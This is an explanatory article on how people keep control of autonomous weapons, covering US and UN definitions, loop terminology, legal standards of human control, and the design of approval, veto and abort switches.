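# Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: Operators, Safety Switches and Military Pressure

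## What autonomous weapons are and how people control them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated by a person, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further action by an operator. Examples include some ships' guns that shoot down incoming missiles and some drones that search an area for radars or tanks. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the US rules on these weapons, said in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. Many of those weapons follow fixed, predictable algorithms, an older style of artificial intelligence (AI).

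The definition above comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy first issued in 2012 and better known as Directive 3000.09. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the "standard" view because the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many states and scholars use similar ones. They also find it very broad. It doesn't require AI, a lethal warhead or a human target, so it covers missile interceptors and landmines, although the department excludes landmines from the directive.

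In September 2026, after more than a decade of talks in Geneva, 128 countries agreed on a text defining *lethal* autonomous weapon systems, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lundgren and Wood observe that the definition largely follows the American wording but adds that the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that kills people. They consider this requirement easy to meet, since even debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people.

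### The steps of an attack

Military planners call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. They divide it in different ways, but six steps cover it. Suppose a drone is looking for tanks. Its sensor detects an object. A person or software identifies the object as an enemy tank rather than a tractor or a friendly vehicle. The tank is then selected as the target from everything in view. A person with the authority to approve the attack does so. The drone engages the tank, perhaps by flying into it. Afterwards, somebody assesses the damage and considers whether to strike again.

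Machines can do most of this. Horowitz described to Schneider a munition that carries an image classifier, software trained on many pictures to recognise one kind of object, such as a Russian tank. The munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker, checks one image after another and attacks when it finds a match. That covers detection, identification, selection and engagement. In the war in Iran, AI has automated or advised on other steps in the chain, before and after firing, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

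Approving an attack means taking responsibility for it, which software cannot do. When a weapon does not need approval for each target, a commander approves the launch beforehand, and that single decision has to cover whatever the weapon later finds.

American policy distinguishes the main categories of weapon by who selects the target. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may still find, track and identify possible targets by itself, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact.

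Diplomats in Geneva have argued over the same steps. At a session in September 2025, the chair's draft covered weapons that can "select and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists whether to add the word "identify" among the most debated issues of that week. By December, the working draft of the United Nations expert group on these weapons, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "identify, select, and engage". On its face, the addition narrows the class, because a weapon now has to perform all three functions to count. A government could argue that a weapon falls outside the definition because a person identified the target.

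### In, on and out of the loop

In public debate, people mostly describe human control by a person's position in relation to a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the loop terms to the directive's categories roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Fielded example |
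|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Selects or approves the target before the weapon engages | Semi-autonomous | Fire-and-forget missile that homes in on a radar |
| Human on the loop | Supervises, and can stop an engagement that the weapon has begun by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous | Phalanx ship's gun in automatic mode |
| Human out of the loop | Activates the weapon, then neither approves nor supervises its engagements | Autonomous | Harpy drone |

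The Phalanx is a large Gatling gun that protects a ship from missiles. If more missiles approach than the crew can deal with, an operator switches on an algorithm that targets them and fires. The crew supervises and can switch it off again. People often take this sort of supervision to mean that a weapon is not autonomous, and the Congressional Research Service too contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones. The directive's glossary is explicit on the point, however: supervised weapons are one kind of autonomous weapon, since they can select and engage targets without further input. An official who calls a weapon "not autonomous" because a crew is watching it has departed from the department's own definition. (The department does exempt some supervised weapons, such as those that defend ships and bases against missiles, from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must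 pass.)

A fire-and-forget missile counts as semi-autonomous because the pilot picks the target. The pilot believes that a certain enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which flies some distance, turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile in between, and Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. The seeker cannot identify which radar the pilot chose, so the department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the chosen target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on. Lundgren and Wood understandably list missiles of this type among the *autonomous* weapons, because the human selection exists only in the procedures around the missile. A person "in the loop" has made a choice at one moment but may not be able to take it back.

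The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, also destroys radars, but it searches for them itself. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, a Russian attack drone deployed in February 2025, can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

The Harpy and the missile differ in whether a person chose a particular radar. The directive applies the same test to groups. A "specific target group" means a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A type of tank does not qualify, however narrow the type. A drone is acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator sends it against the column of tanks that a scout has just reported, but as an autonomous weapon if the order is to attack any tank of a certain model in the valley. The chair of the Geneva group took nearly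 the same position in September 2026. In an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the chair explains that a specific group of targets is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, and that a weapon still falls within the definition if it is given a class of targets and decides which of them to strike.

The test gets harder to apply once the target moves. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The longer they search, the less the commander's original choice determines what they hit.

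The same weapon can also change category without any change to its hardware. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone's category is contested. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it against retreating fighters and supply convoys without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. The maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

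The American directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous based on how the armed forces intend it to work, while the chair in Geneva emphasized what the weapon can do, whatever the purpose of its design. A drone that could do everything alone, but is used under orders that require a person's approval, would be semi-autonomous under the directive and would seem to count as autonomous under the Geneva definition. So a claim that a human is in the loop may describe what a machine is able to do, or it may describe a setting or standing order that officers can change in an afternoon.

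### Why armed forces want autonomy

Speed is the oldest reason for making weapons autonomous. A Phalanx crew under missile attack, for example, has no time to discuss each missile. The Pentagon now applies this argument much more widely. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revised doctrine on choosing targets that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The doctrine contrasts current systems, where a human initiates actions, with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. Such systems save time partly by cutting the time a person would have spent on approval.

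Armed forces also want large numbers of drones. Anduril advertises teams of cheap autonomous systems under a single operator, which appeals to an army short of trained pilots. But one operator cannot closely watch the camera feeds from dozens of drones, so each added drone leaves less attention for the others.

In Ukraine, Russian forces constantly jammed the radio links that Ukrainian pilots used to fly explosive drones by camera. Some Ukrainian weapons can therefore finish the last kilometre alone, Horowitz told Schneider, using a stored library of targets that they have permission to hit. Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, divided the work in a similar way. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could keep flying, prioritise targets and detonate after losing the signal. Jamming also weakens human control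 because a command to stop usually travels over the same link as the pilot's other commands, so it gets blocked too.

US officials also make a humanitarian case. In a 2018 white paper summarised by the Congressional Research Service, they argued that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. Horowitz makes the same point about existing guided weapons by comparing them with the area bombing of the Second World War.

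### Software that advises but does not fire

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to people but does not fire a weapon. If a program ranks a list of buildings, an officer approves one and a pilot bombs it, no autonomous weapon is involved. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and a program that produces a list is not clearly one.

The distinction is sound, but it can make an official assurance sound stronger than it is. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements could be true of a headquarters in which software proposed every target and tired officers accepted nearly all of them. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Schneider, summing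 up the conversation with Horowitz, sees the real danger less in killer drones than in generals who trust their dashboards too much. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would close a gap in the rules, but it would also bring a great deal of ordinary headquarters software under a policy that the Pentagon wrote for missiles and drones.

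### The law and the two standards

The law of armed conflict puts the same duties on the people who plan and carry out an attack whether a person or a weapon selects the target. Distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

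All of these are judgments about a particular place and time, and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to make them in advance. In comments on a draft of the Geneva text, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) argued that a ban on using these weapons where nobody can anticipate and limit their effects puts into practice the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks.

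Governments and campaigners disagree about how much human control the law requires. Many states and campaign groups favour "meaningful human control", the standard that people must have real influence over each use of force. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that a key component of meaningful control is that users understand how the system functions, and that there can be no meaningful accountability without such control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the wording of Directive 3000.09. American officials have called "appropriate" a flexible term, since the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the standard requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use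 the weapon, but not manual control of it.

Just Security notes that neither phrase has an agreed definition. A government can therefore claim to meet either standard without revealing much about what its operators do, and testing the claim requires looking at the actual means of control.

### Safety switches

The most useful name for those means is "safety switch", used broadly for any device, software limit or procedure that lets a person withhold, stop or narrow a weapon's use of force. Examples include a red button, a boundary on a map that the weapon may not cross, and a timer that ends its search. Another is a line in the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when, where and against whom its members may use force, that forbids automatic mode near an airport.

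Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires several safety switches. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating a system's functions. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask an operator for further input. The possible switches depend on the weapon. The crew of a Phalanx can stop the gun while it is firing. People can control a fire-and-forget missile only before launch, and after that only the limits engineers built into it can restrict what it does.

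Whether a claim of human control is true depends on how armed forces add safety switches as they let weapons carry out more of the attack. It also depends on whether those switches stay in place during a war, when operators are tired, the radio link is gone and the side that waits for approval may lose a ship.

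## Choosing which decisions a person keeps

To keep people in control of a weapon, somebody first has to list the decisions in an attack and settle whether a person or the machine makes each one, and when. During design, engineers determine what the weapon can recognise as a target, such as an object with the speed and heat of a missile. During planning, officers choose the area, the hours and the kinds of target. At launch, a commander judges whether the plan still fits the situation. During the attack, an operator may be able to approve a target, veto it or stop the weapon.

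When people "give" a decision to a machine, they usually just make it earlier. Nathan Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that weapons do not decide anything and only execute processes that people have set up. If a drone attacks a truck by itself, an engineer decided months earlier what counts as a truck, and an officer decided that morning that trucks in the valley were fair targets, both without having seen that particular truck.

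How far ahead a person can decide to attack a target depends on how quickly the facts about it can change. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, separates targets that are military by nature from targets that are military only because of how somebody uses them. A missile flying at a ship is as valid a target when it arrives as it was when the crew switched on the gun. A house is a lawful target only while enemy troops use it. A person's status can change fastest, since a soldier may surrender at any moment. A commander can therefore decide hours ahead to shoot down missiles, but somebody must be watching a man in a doorway to decide whether to shoot him.

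Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. On one reading, it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers everyone in its area who fits its target profile. On their view, the commander has to judge the whole search area and period when switching the weapon on, which is a strong legal reason to keep the area small and the period short.

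### Three kinds of control

Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that people can exert control in various ways and that workable policy needs a careful taxonomy of them. The SIPRI and Red Cross report groups them into limits on the weapon, limits on the environment, and human supervision.

Besides boundaries and timers, limits on the weapon include restrictions on the kinds of target it may attack and the damage it can do, and fail-safes that make it stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or strays. Engineers build in some of these limits and users set others before launch. But sensors measure things like heat, shape and speed, while the law protects people and objects according to what they are doing. Even a very exact profile of a van used by enemy troops will therefore also match a plumber's van.

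Limits on the environment keep the wrong people and objects away from the weapon. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn off ships and aircraft by radio. On land, armies use fences and signs. Armies relied on these around minefields because nobody can supervise a buried mine. The fences and signs failed to protect civilians, and the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 prohibited anti-personnel mines.

Supervision takes a working radio link, an understanding of the system and enough time to act. It also takes more people than armed forces might like. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

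N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

A team of drones needs one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer overall. One drone with one payload needs three people, and ten such drones need 21. Companies advertise whole teams of drones run by a single operator, which is far fewer people than this.

The report also says that an operator may choose from a list of targets that a machine has drawn up, or approve a single target that it has picked. If the operator rubber-stamps the result, Boulanin and colleagues regard the weapon as an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled.

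The three kinds of control can partly make up for one another. If an enemy can jam the link, users need a narrower list of targets and better fail-safes. If users cannot keep civilians out of an area, they need to supervise the weapon more closely. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that most situations call for all three kinds, and that users could do without supervision only in the most static and predictable surroundings. Weapons aimed at people would probably need supervision everywhere.

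These conclusions are informed judgment, based on a two-day workshop where experts worked through fictional scenarios, and on further research. Nobody has tested the combinations in the field. But an outsider can use the conclusions to ask any official whether the user could be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in that particular place, and whether the user exercised judgment and intent in that particular attack.

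### Weapons hold, weapons tight and weapons free

Air-defence units already vary their authority to fire with the situation. A senior air-defence commander, or a subordinate with delegated authority, declares a "weapons control status" for a certain area and time. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), a field manual, defines three:

- **Weapons hold:** units may fire only in self-defence or on the order of a higher authority.
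- **Weapons tight:** units may fire only at targets identified as hostile under the rules of engagement. This is the normal status.
- **Weapons free:** units may fire at any target not positively identified as friendly.

A crew has to leave an unknown aircraft alone under weapons tight but may shoot it down under weapons free. Commanders can set different statuses for different weapons, volumes of airspace or types of aircraft, so a ship's crew might be free to fire at missiles while holding fire against aeroplanes.

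Will Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, writing for Blaze Media (2026), proposes governing autonomous weapons by the same statuses. In a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait with little civilian traffic, a commander could set the status to weapons tight or weapons free. In downtown Tehran, only weapons hold would be acceptable. Thibeau points out that a status is a named decision that someone is responsible for, whereas outsiders cannot see who is responsible for a property of an algorithm. Knowing who made the decision would help anyone who later has to investigate a strike.

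The statuses were made for human crews, however, and they leave gaps when a machine does the identifying. Thibeau treats weapons hold as a rule that a person must authorise each engagement, but the Army's definition also permits fire in self-defence, so somebody would have to decide whether a weapon may determine by itself that it is under attack. Weapons tight is only as strict as the criteria for calling something hostile. Under the Army's manual, commanders may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in an attack posture or does not give the proper friendly identification code. An aircraft with a broken transponder could meet the last criterion. A good crew might notice that it is flying like an airliner, but a weapon can only apply the criteria it has.

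Thibeau replies to sceptics that the country already trusts commanders to set weapons control statuses for human crews. This addresses doubts about commanders, but not about the criteria for calling a target hostile. Someone told that a weapon was at "weapons tight" would still need to see the list of things that counted as hostile to know what it was allowed to attack.

### One weapon in three settings

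Suppose the armed forces have a launcher of small interceptor drones. Each interceptor can find an incoming missile or drone with its own seeker, select it and ram it without an operator's help. The same launcher is used on a ship in open sea, at an air base beside a town, and with a brigade that wants to send the interceptors to search for targets over a front line. A defensible division of the decisions might look like this.

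| Decision | Ship in open sea | Base beside a town | Over a front line |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it attack? | Fast objects heading for the ship | Large rockets heading for the base, and small drones | Listed types of drone in the air, and nothing on the ground |
| Where and for how long? | Inside a declared zone, while the crew expects an attack | Inside the base's defence zone, away from the rooftops | In a small box of sky, for minutes |
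| Who approves each engagement? | Nobody. The captain approves automatic mode beforehand and the crew can stop it | An operator, except against rockets | An operator while the link works, and otherwise the commander at launch |
| Which status? | Free against missiles, hold against aircraft | Tight against rockets, hold against drones | Tight |

The ship is the easiest case for autonomy, because nobody aboard has time to judge each missile. The crew no longer approves each shot, and compensates by keeping the target profile narrow and warning others to leave the area. Even at sea, the area may not be empty. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US warship with the Aegis air-defence system, shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655. The table therefore gives aircraft a stricter status than missiles.

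A base commander controls the airspace around the base better than the ground beneath it. The U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), an advisory paper on doctrine, describes a "base defense zone", a volume of air with its own procedures for entry, exit and identification. The zone extends as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach, which may be well beyond the fence. The people living under it have not agreed to keep clear, and wreckage will fall on them whether or not the interceptor hits the right target. Small drones could also belong to a hobbyist or the police, so an operator should look at each one. Large rockets are different because air-defence units generally treat them as hostile and have little time to discuss them.

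Inside the United States, a base commander also needs the civil aviation authority to restrict the airspace. The authority did this over the navy's submarine bases at Kings Bay and Bangor, partly to reduce low flights and make hostile aircraft easier to identify. When an aircraft enters the restricted area, it alerts the security force, whose members then choose a response. The restriction improves their judgment because there are fewer innocent aircraft to confuse them.

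Every kind of control gets weaker over the front line. The brigade cannot clear the area, the enemy jams the link, and both armies may fly the same model of drone. People then rely mostly on the limits they set before launch. Those may be enough for an interceptor that spends ten minutes attacking drones in an area where the brigade has grounded its own, but not if an officer, pleased with the results, adds vehicles or soldiers to the target list. The hardware would be the same, but people would have to judge before launch who is in a vehicle or whether a soldier is surrendering, which they could not do.

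Ramos (2026), who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes much the same distinction in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Ramos thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat on the ground.

### How much control is enough

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group, called on the UK government to require "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the debate. The word "individual" makes the demand strict, because a commander who approves a day of hunting for targets has not controlled each attack made that day.

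One argument for human control is that people who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit are more likely to harm civilians. Another is that, whatever the outcome, whoever takes a life must have reasons for it and be able to explain them to others. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines determine when to use force against humans reduces those humans to objects. Unlike a weapon that fires whenever its sensor data match a profile, a soldier can also show mercy when the law would permit a shot.

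In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2025) is unimpressed by the comparison with soldiers, arguing that bias, negative emotions and physical limits profoundly distort human decisions in combat. Ramos's own story could serve as evidence. Twenty hours into a firefight, the radio intercepts, the snipers and the machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place. Ramos gave permission to fire, but it was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

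Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that their objection never assumed that people behave well in war. They object to the machine because it is not human, however flawed people are. This reply defends the argument about the act of killing but not the argument about results, which would favour the machine wherever it made fewer mistakes. Supporters of meaningful human control often use both arguments together, but only the first would still hold if the weapon were very accurate. Ramos suggests a compromise in which software might have flagged contradictions in the reports that day while a person still made the decision.

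Wood's complaint is more practical. A rule that people must directly control every attack would forbid ship defences and the systems that protect tanks from rockets, which armed forces have used for decades. Wood calls the rule a "ban in disguise". Supporters can answer by applying it only to weapons that attack or endanger people. Boulanin and colleagues mention incoming missiles, rockets and drones with nobody aboard as a possible exception even on a strict ethical view. This is a good answer, but it means accepting that the necessary control depends on the target and the place.

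The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" starts from that point and fits the three settings above easily. Critics can fairly object that it sets no minimum. The same department that wants a faster weapon also judges what is appropriate, and few arrangements would plainly violate the standard. Defenders can point to the accompanying requirements in Directive 3000.09, for example that trained operators must be able to understand the system readily and get transparent feedback on its status. Inspectors can check these requirements, but the requirements do not settle which decisions a person must never give up. An outsider can therefore learn little from the standard until a named officer has written down the level chosen for a given weapon and place. Geneva negotiators have meanwhile moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which borrows from both camps.

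### Judgment before launch

Wood defends even weapons that nobody supervises or can recall after launch. A thermostat, in Wood's example, still carries out its owner's wishes after the owner sets a temperature and leaves. Another example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a responsible commander would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are at home and tanks are still in the field. By choosing the place, the hour, the sensors and the target list, the commander limits what can happen until the weapon is an extension of the commander's will. Wood borrows the writer Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that people need to be in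 the policy loop.

Decisions made before an attack can miss something, such as a farmer ploughing at night. Boulanin and colleagues argue that these decisions cannot replace control at the point of use, because the law requires attackers to call off an attack when they learn that the target is not military. If a weapon has no supervisor and no communications link, nobody will learn this in time. Wood answers that the same is true of artillery shells, anti-tank mines and fire-and-forget missiles, and that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. In Wood's view, longer distances and times simply call for more precautions.

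The comparison holds for a weapon that searches a small area for a few minutes. It becomes less convincing the longer the weapon searches, because the commander's knowledge gets older while the weapon keeps finding new objects. Wood accepts narrow limits on time and place, excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and says the argument is not a positive case for unsupervised weapons.

Wood's idea of control is also very broad. Wood holds that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of it while using it with gross negligence. If so, proof that a weapon was under human control says little about whether anyone used it with care. Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith, which is a fair starting point for a philosopher but not for a reader who has to judge an official's assurance.

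The argument's most useful point may be its warning about software that only advises. When a program recommends a target first, the person's later thinking starts from that recommendation. Wood calls systems that people defer to in this way "will-offloading". An officer who plans an unsupervised attack in detail may exercise more judgment than one who clicks "approve" on a hundred suggestions.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human control as a series of judgments by designers, commanders and operators, beginning in the laboratory. Designers choose the training data and the layout of the operator's screen, and poor data can cause a weapon to misidentify targets systematically. Commanders set the area, the time and the categories of target. Operators guide, observe and terminate the weapon's operation, and may have the least control.

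When so many people share the judgment, each may treat it as someone else's. The engineer who chose the data and the commander who chose the village can each point to the other's decision. Who answers for a wrongful attack is a separate question. The article would require states to specify who makes each judgment, and when and where. With that record, the approach improves on a vague promise of control. But an engineer choosing data years earlier cannot know which village the weapon will fly over, so even a good choice of data cannot replace a commander's look at the village when the weapon is used.

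### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing the term "control" with "command". They think "control" implies that a person continually watches and corrects a machine, which slows the machine down and requires a communications link that the enemy will attack. Under mission command, which Western armies already use for people, a commander explains the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to do the job. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines.

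The paper's example is a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves after learning of it. The paper presents this as a success for mission command.

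For a weapon, the same success would be alarming, because the limit gave way when the link failed and nobody could enforce it. A commander can approve a detour afterwards, but approving a missile strike afterwards does not help the people it hit. American air-defence crews follow a firmer rule. If a unit loses all communications, its commander takes over the decision to fire, but the existing rules of engagement and weapons control status still apply.

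Mission command also depends on mutual trust, a principle that the paper's table marks as inapplicable to machines. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a commander can have confidence in a machine once it has been tested and certified and the two have trained together, and that designers can constrain its choices. That might work if the orders separated preferences, which the machine may trade against each other, from limits on force, which it may never relax. They also mention an earlier version of the idea that seems safer for weapons, in which a scholar named Devitt proposed advance directives. These are modelled on the instructions patients leave for their doctors and set out well-bounded actions for a range of situations.

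### The trouble with the words

Several critics think the vocabulary misleads people. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, describes "the loop" as generally representing a decision-making process, which leaves open which decision is meant. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) complains that US defence officials reassure audiences that policy will always require a human in the loop. US policy has never required this, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, tries to dispel the same myth. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* lists bored supervisors, machines too fast to challenge and network delays as problems with "on the loop". Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create a false sense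 of security. The terms are still useful for classifying weapons, as long as nobody takes them as a measure of how well the person is judging.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026), a writer on military technology, argues that the word "meaningful" is too vague to describe human control, since it can mean a hand on the trigger or a line of code written years before. Holland Michel also finds the word too passive, because a user can have "a kill-switch that you'll never touch" and still seem to have meaningful control. Holland Michel prefers "mindful" control, in which the user is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when fatigue or prejudice may be affecting a decision.

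"Mindful" is hardly more precise, and an inspector cannot see what an operator is thinking. Holland Michel also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, which seems to rule out the ship's defence against missiles unless the mindful act is the captain's decision to switch on automatic mode. But a modest version of the proposal avoids most of these problems. After an accident, investigators could ask whether the user had been attentive and had questioned the machine's output. Designers could make a weapon's controls require the user to check a second source for civilians near the target before approving an attack.

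## Designing the controls that stop or limit a weapon

A commander's decision about what a weapon may attack has little effect until engineers build controls that enforce it. Some safety switches, such as an approval button or an abort command, let an operator act during the attack. Others, such as a timer or a list of permitted targets, work automatically.

A switch that depends on an operator can fail in more ways than one that doesn't, because even a working abort button is useless if the operator cannot see that anything is wrong.

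### Approval before firing

A weapon that needs approval before firing finds a target and then waits for a person to approve the strike. This guards against sensor errors, such as identifying a tractor as a tank, and against changes since the planning stage, such as an ambulance pulling up beside the tank.

An operator's approval adds little if the operator sees only what the machine has concluded. Someone who sees only a red box labelled "tank" cannot tell that the object is a tractor. Approval can also cover more than the operator examined, for example when one click releases fire on ten objects. It can also be out of date by the time the weapon fires. Designers can deal with this by making each approval expire after, say, half a minute, so that the weapon cannot fire without a new one.

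An operator may choose from a machine's list or approve its selection. Boulanin and colleagues also describe a weaker role, in which the operator can only cancel an attack that the machine will carry out if the operator does nothing.

### What silence means

If the operator does nothing, the weapon holds fire under a consent rule but fires under a veto rule. The operator's screen could look almost identical in both cases, with the same picture, countdown and pair of buttons, and differ only in what happens when the countdown reaches zero.

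An operator may not respond because they checked the target and found nothing wrong, but also because they are distracted, busy with another target or injured, or because the request never arrived. In all of these cases, a weapon that needs the operator's consent holds fire, while one that attacks unless vetoed goes ahead.

The right default depends on how bad and how likely each mistake is. Under a consent rule, a missile may hit the ship because nobody pressed a button in time, whereas under a veto rule the ship may shoot down an airliner because nobody objected. The interceptor launcher described earlier could therefore use a veto rule against missiles at sea and a consent rule against small drones beside a town.

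Operators' formal power to veto a shot did not prevent the US Army's Patriot air-defence system from shooting down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Puscas (2022) reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They were also poorly trained for such a complex system, and its displays were confusing and at times incorrect. It is hard to tell how much the ten-second limit alone contributed to the shootdowns.

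An official who says that operators "can always stop" a weapon is describing a veto rule, though listeners may think someone approves each shot. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine describes a future in which AI initiates actions while people monitor, which also sounds more like veto than consent.

### The time budget

Simple arithmetic can show whether a consent rule is practical for a defensive weapon:

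time to decide = (detection range − last safe engagement range) ÷ closing speed − processing time

The detection range is the distance at which the sensor first sees the object. The last safe engagement range is the closest the object can come before it is too late to fire at it safely. Processing time covers everything except the person's thinking, including the time it takes for the software to classify the object, for the picture to reach the screen and for the command to travel back.

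Suppose small drones approach an air base at 40 metres per second, and an operator must approve each shot. The sensor detects each drone at 3 kilometres, and the base must engage it by 500 metres. The drone covers the 2,500 metres between those points in 62.5 seconds. If each review takes 15 seconds, one operator can check four drones in that time, but ten arriving together would need 150 seconds.

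The table varies the invented figures, leaving out processing time and keeping each review at 15 seconds.

| Detection range | Closing speed | Time available | Drones one operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 40 m/s | 62.5 seconds | 4 |
| 1.5 km | 40 m/s | 25 seconds | 1 |
| 3 km | 80 m/s | 31.25 seconds | 2 |
| 6.5 km | 40 m/s | 150 seconds | 10 |

These are best cases. In the first row, 2.5 seconds of processing leaves exactly a minute, enough for four reviews, but any slower processing reduces the number to three. The delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes, according to Boulanin and colleagues, so a slow link could use up all the available time. The calculation also assumes the operator is alert and starts at once. On the other hand, drones that arrive in a line rather than all together give the operator more time for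 the ones at the back.

A weapon's default when its operator doesn't respond matters most once the operator runs out of time. If ten drones arrive and the operator checks only four, a weapon that needs consent to fire lets the other six through, while a weapon that fires unless vetoed will fire at six objects that nobody has looked at.

The base could buy a sensor with a range of 6.5 kilometres, or divide the drones among three operators. It could also let one person approve the ten as a group, which is quick, but the approval would cover any police drone among them. Cutting each review to about six seconds would in theory fit the time available, but the operator might do little more than glance at each picture.

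An outsider can use the same arithmetic to check a claim that a person approves every engagement. Armed forces will rarely publish the range of their sensors, but they could disclose how many targets they expect one operator to review in a minute and what the weapon does with targets the operator doesn't review.

### Abort during an attack

An abort command lets operators stop an attack if they discover a mistake after it has begun, such as when a child walks into the target area. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon malfunctions. A weapon whose abort command takes effect too late to prevent that damage does not meet this definition.

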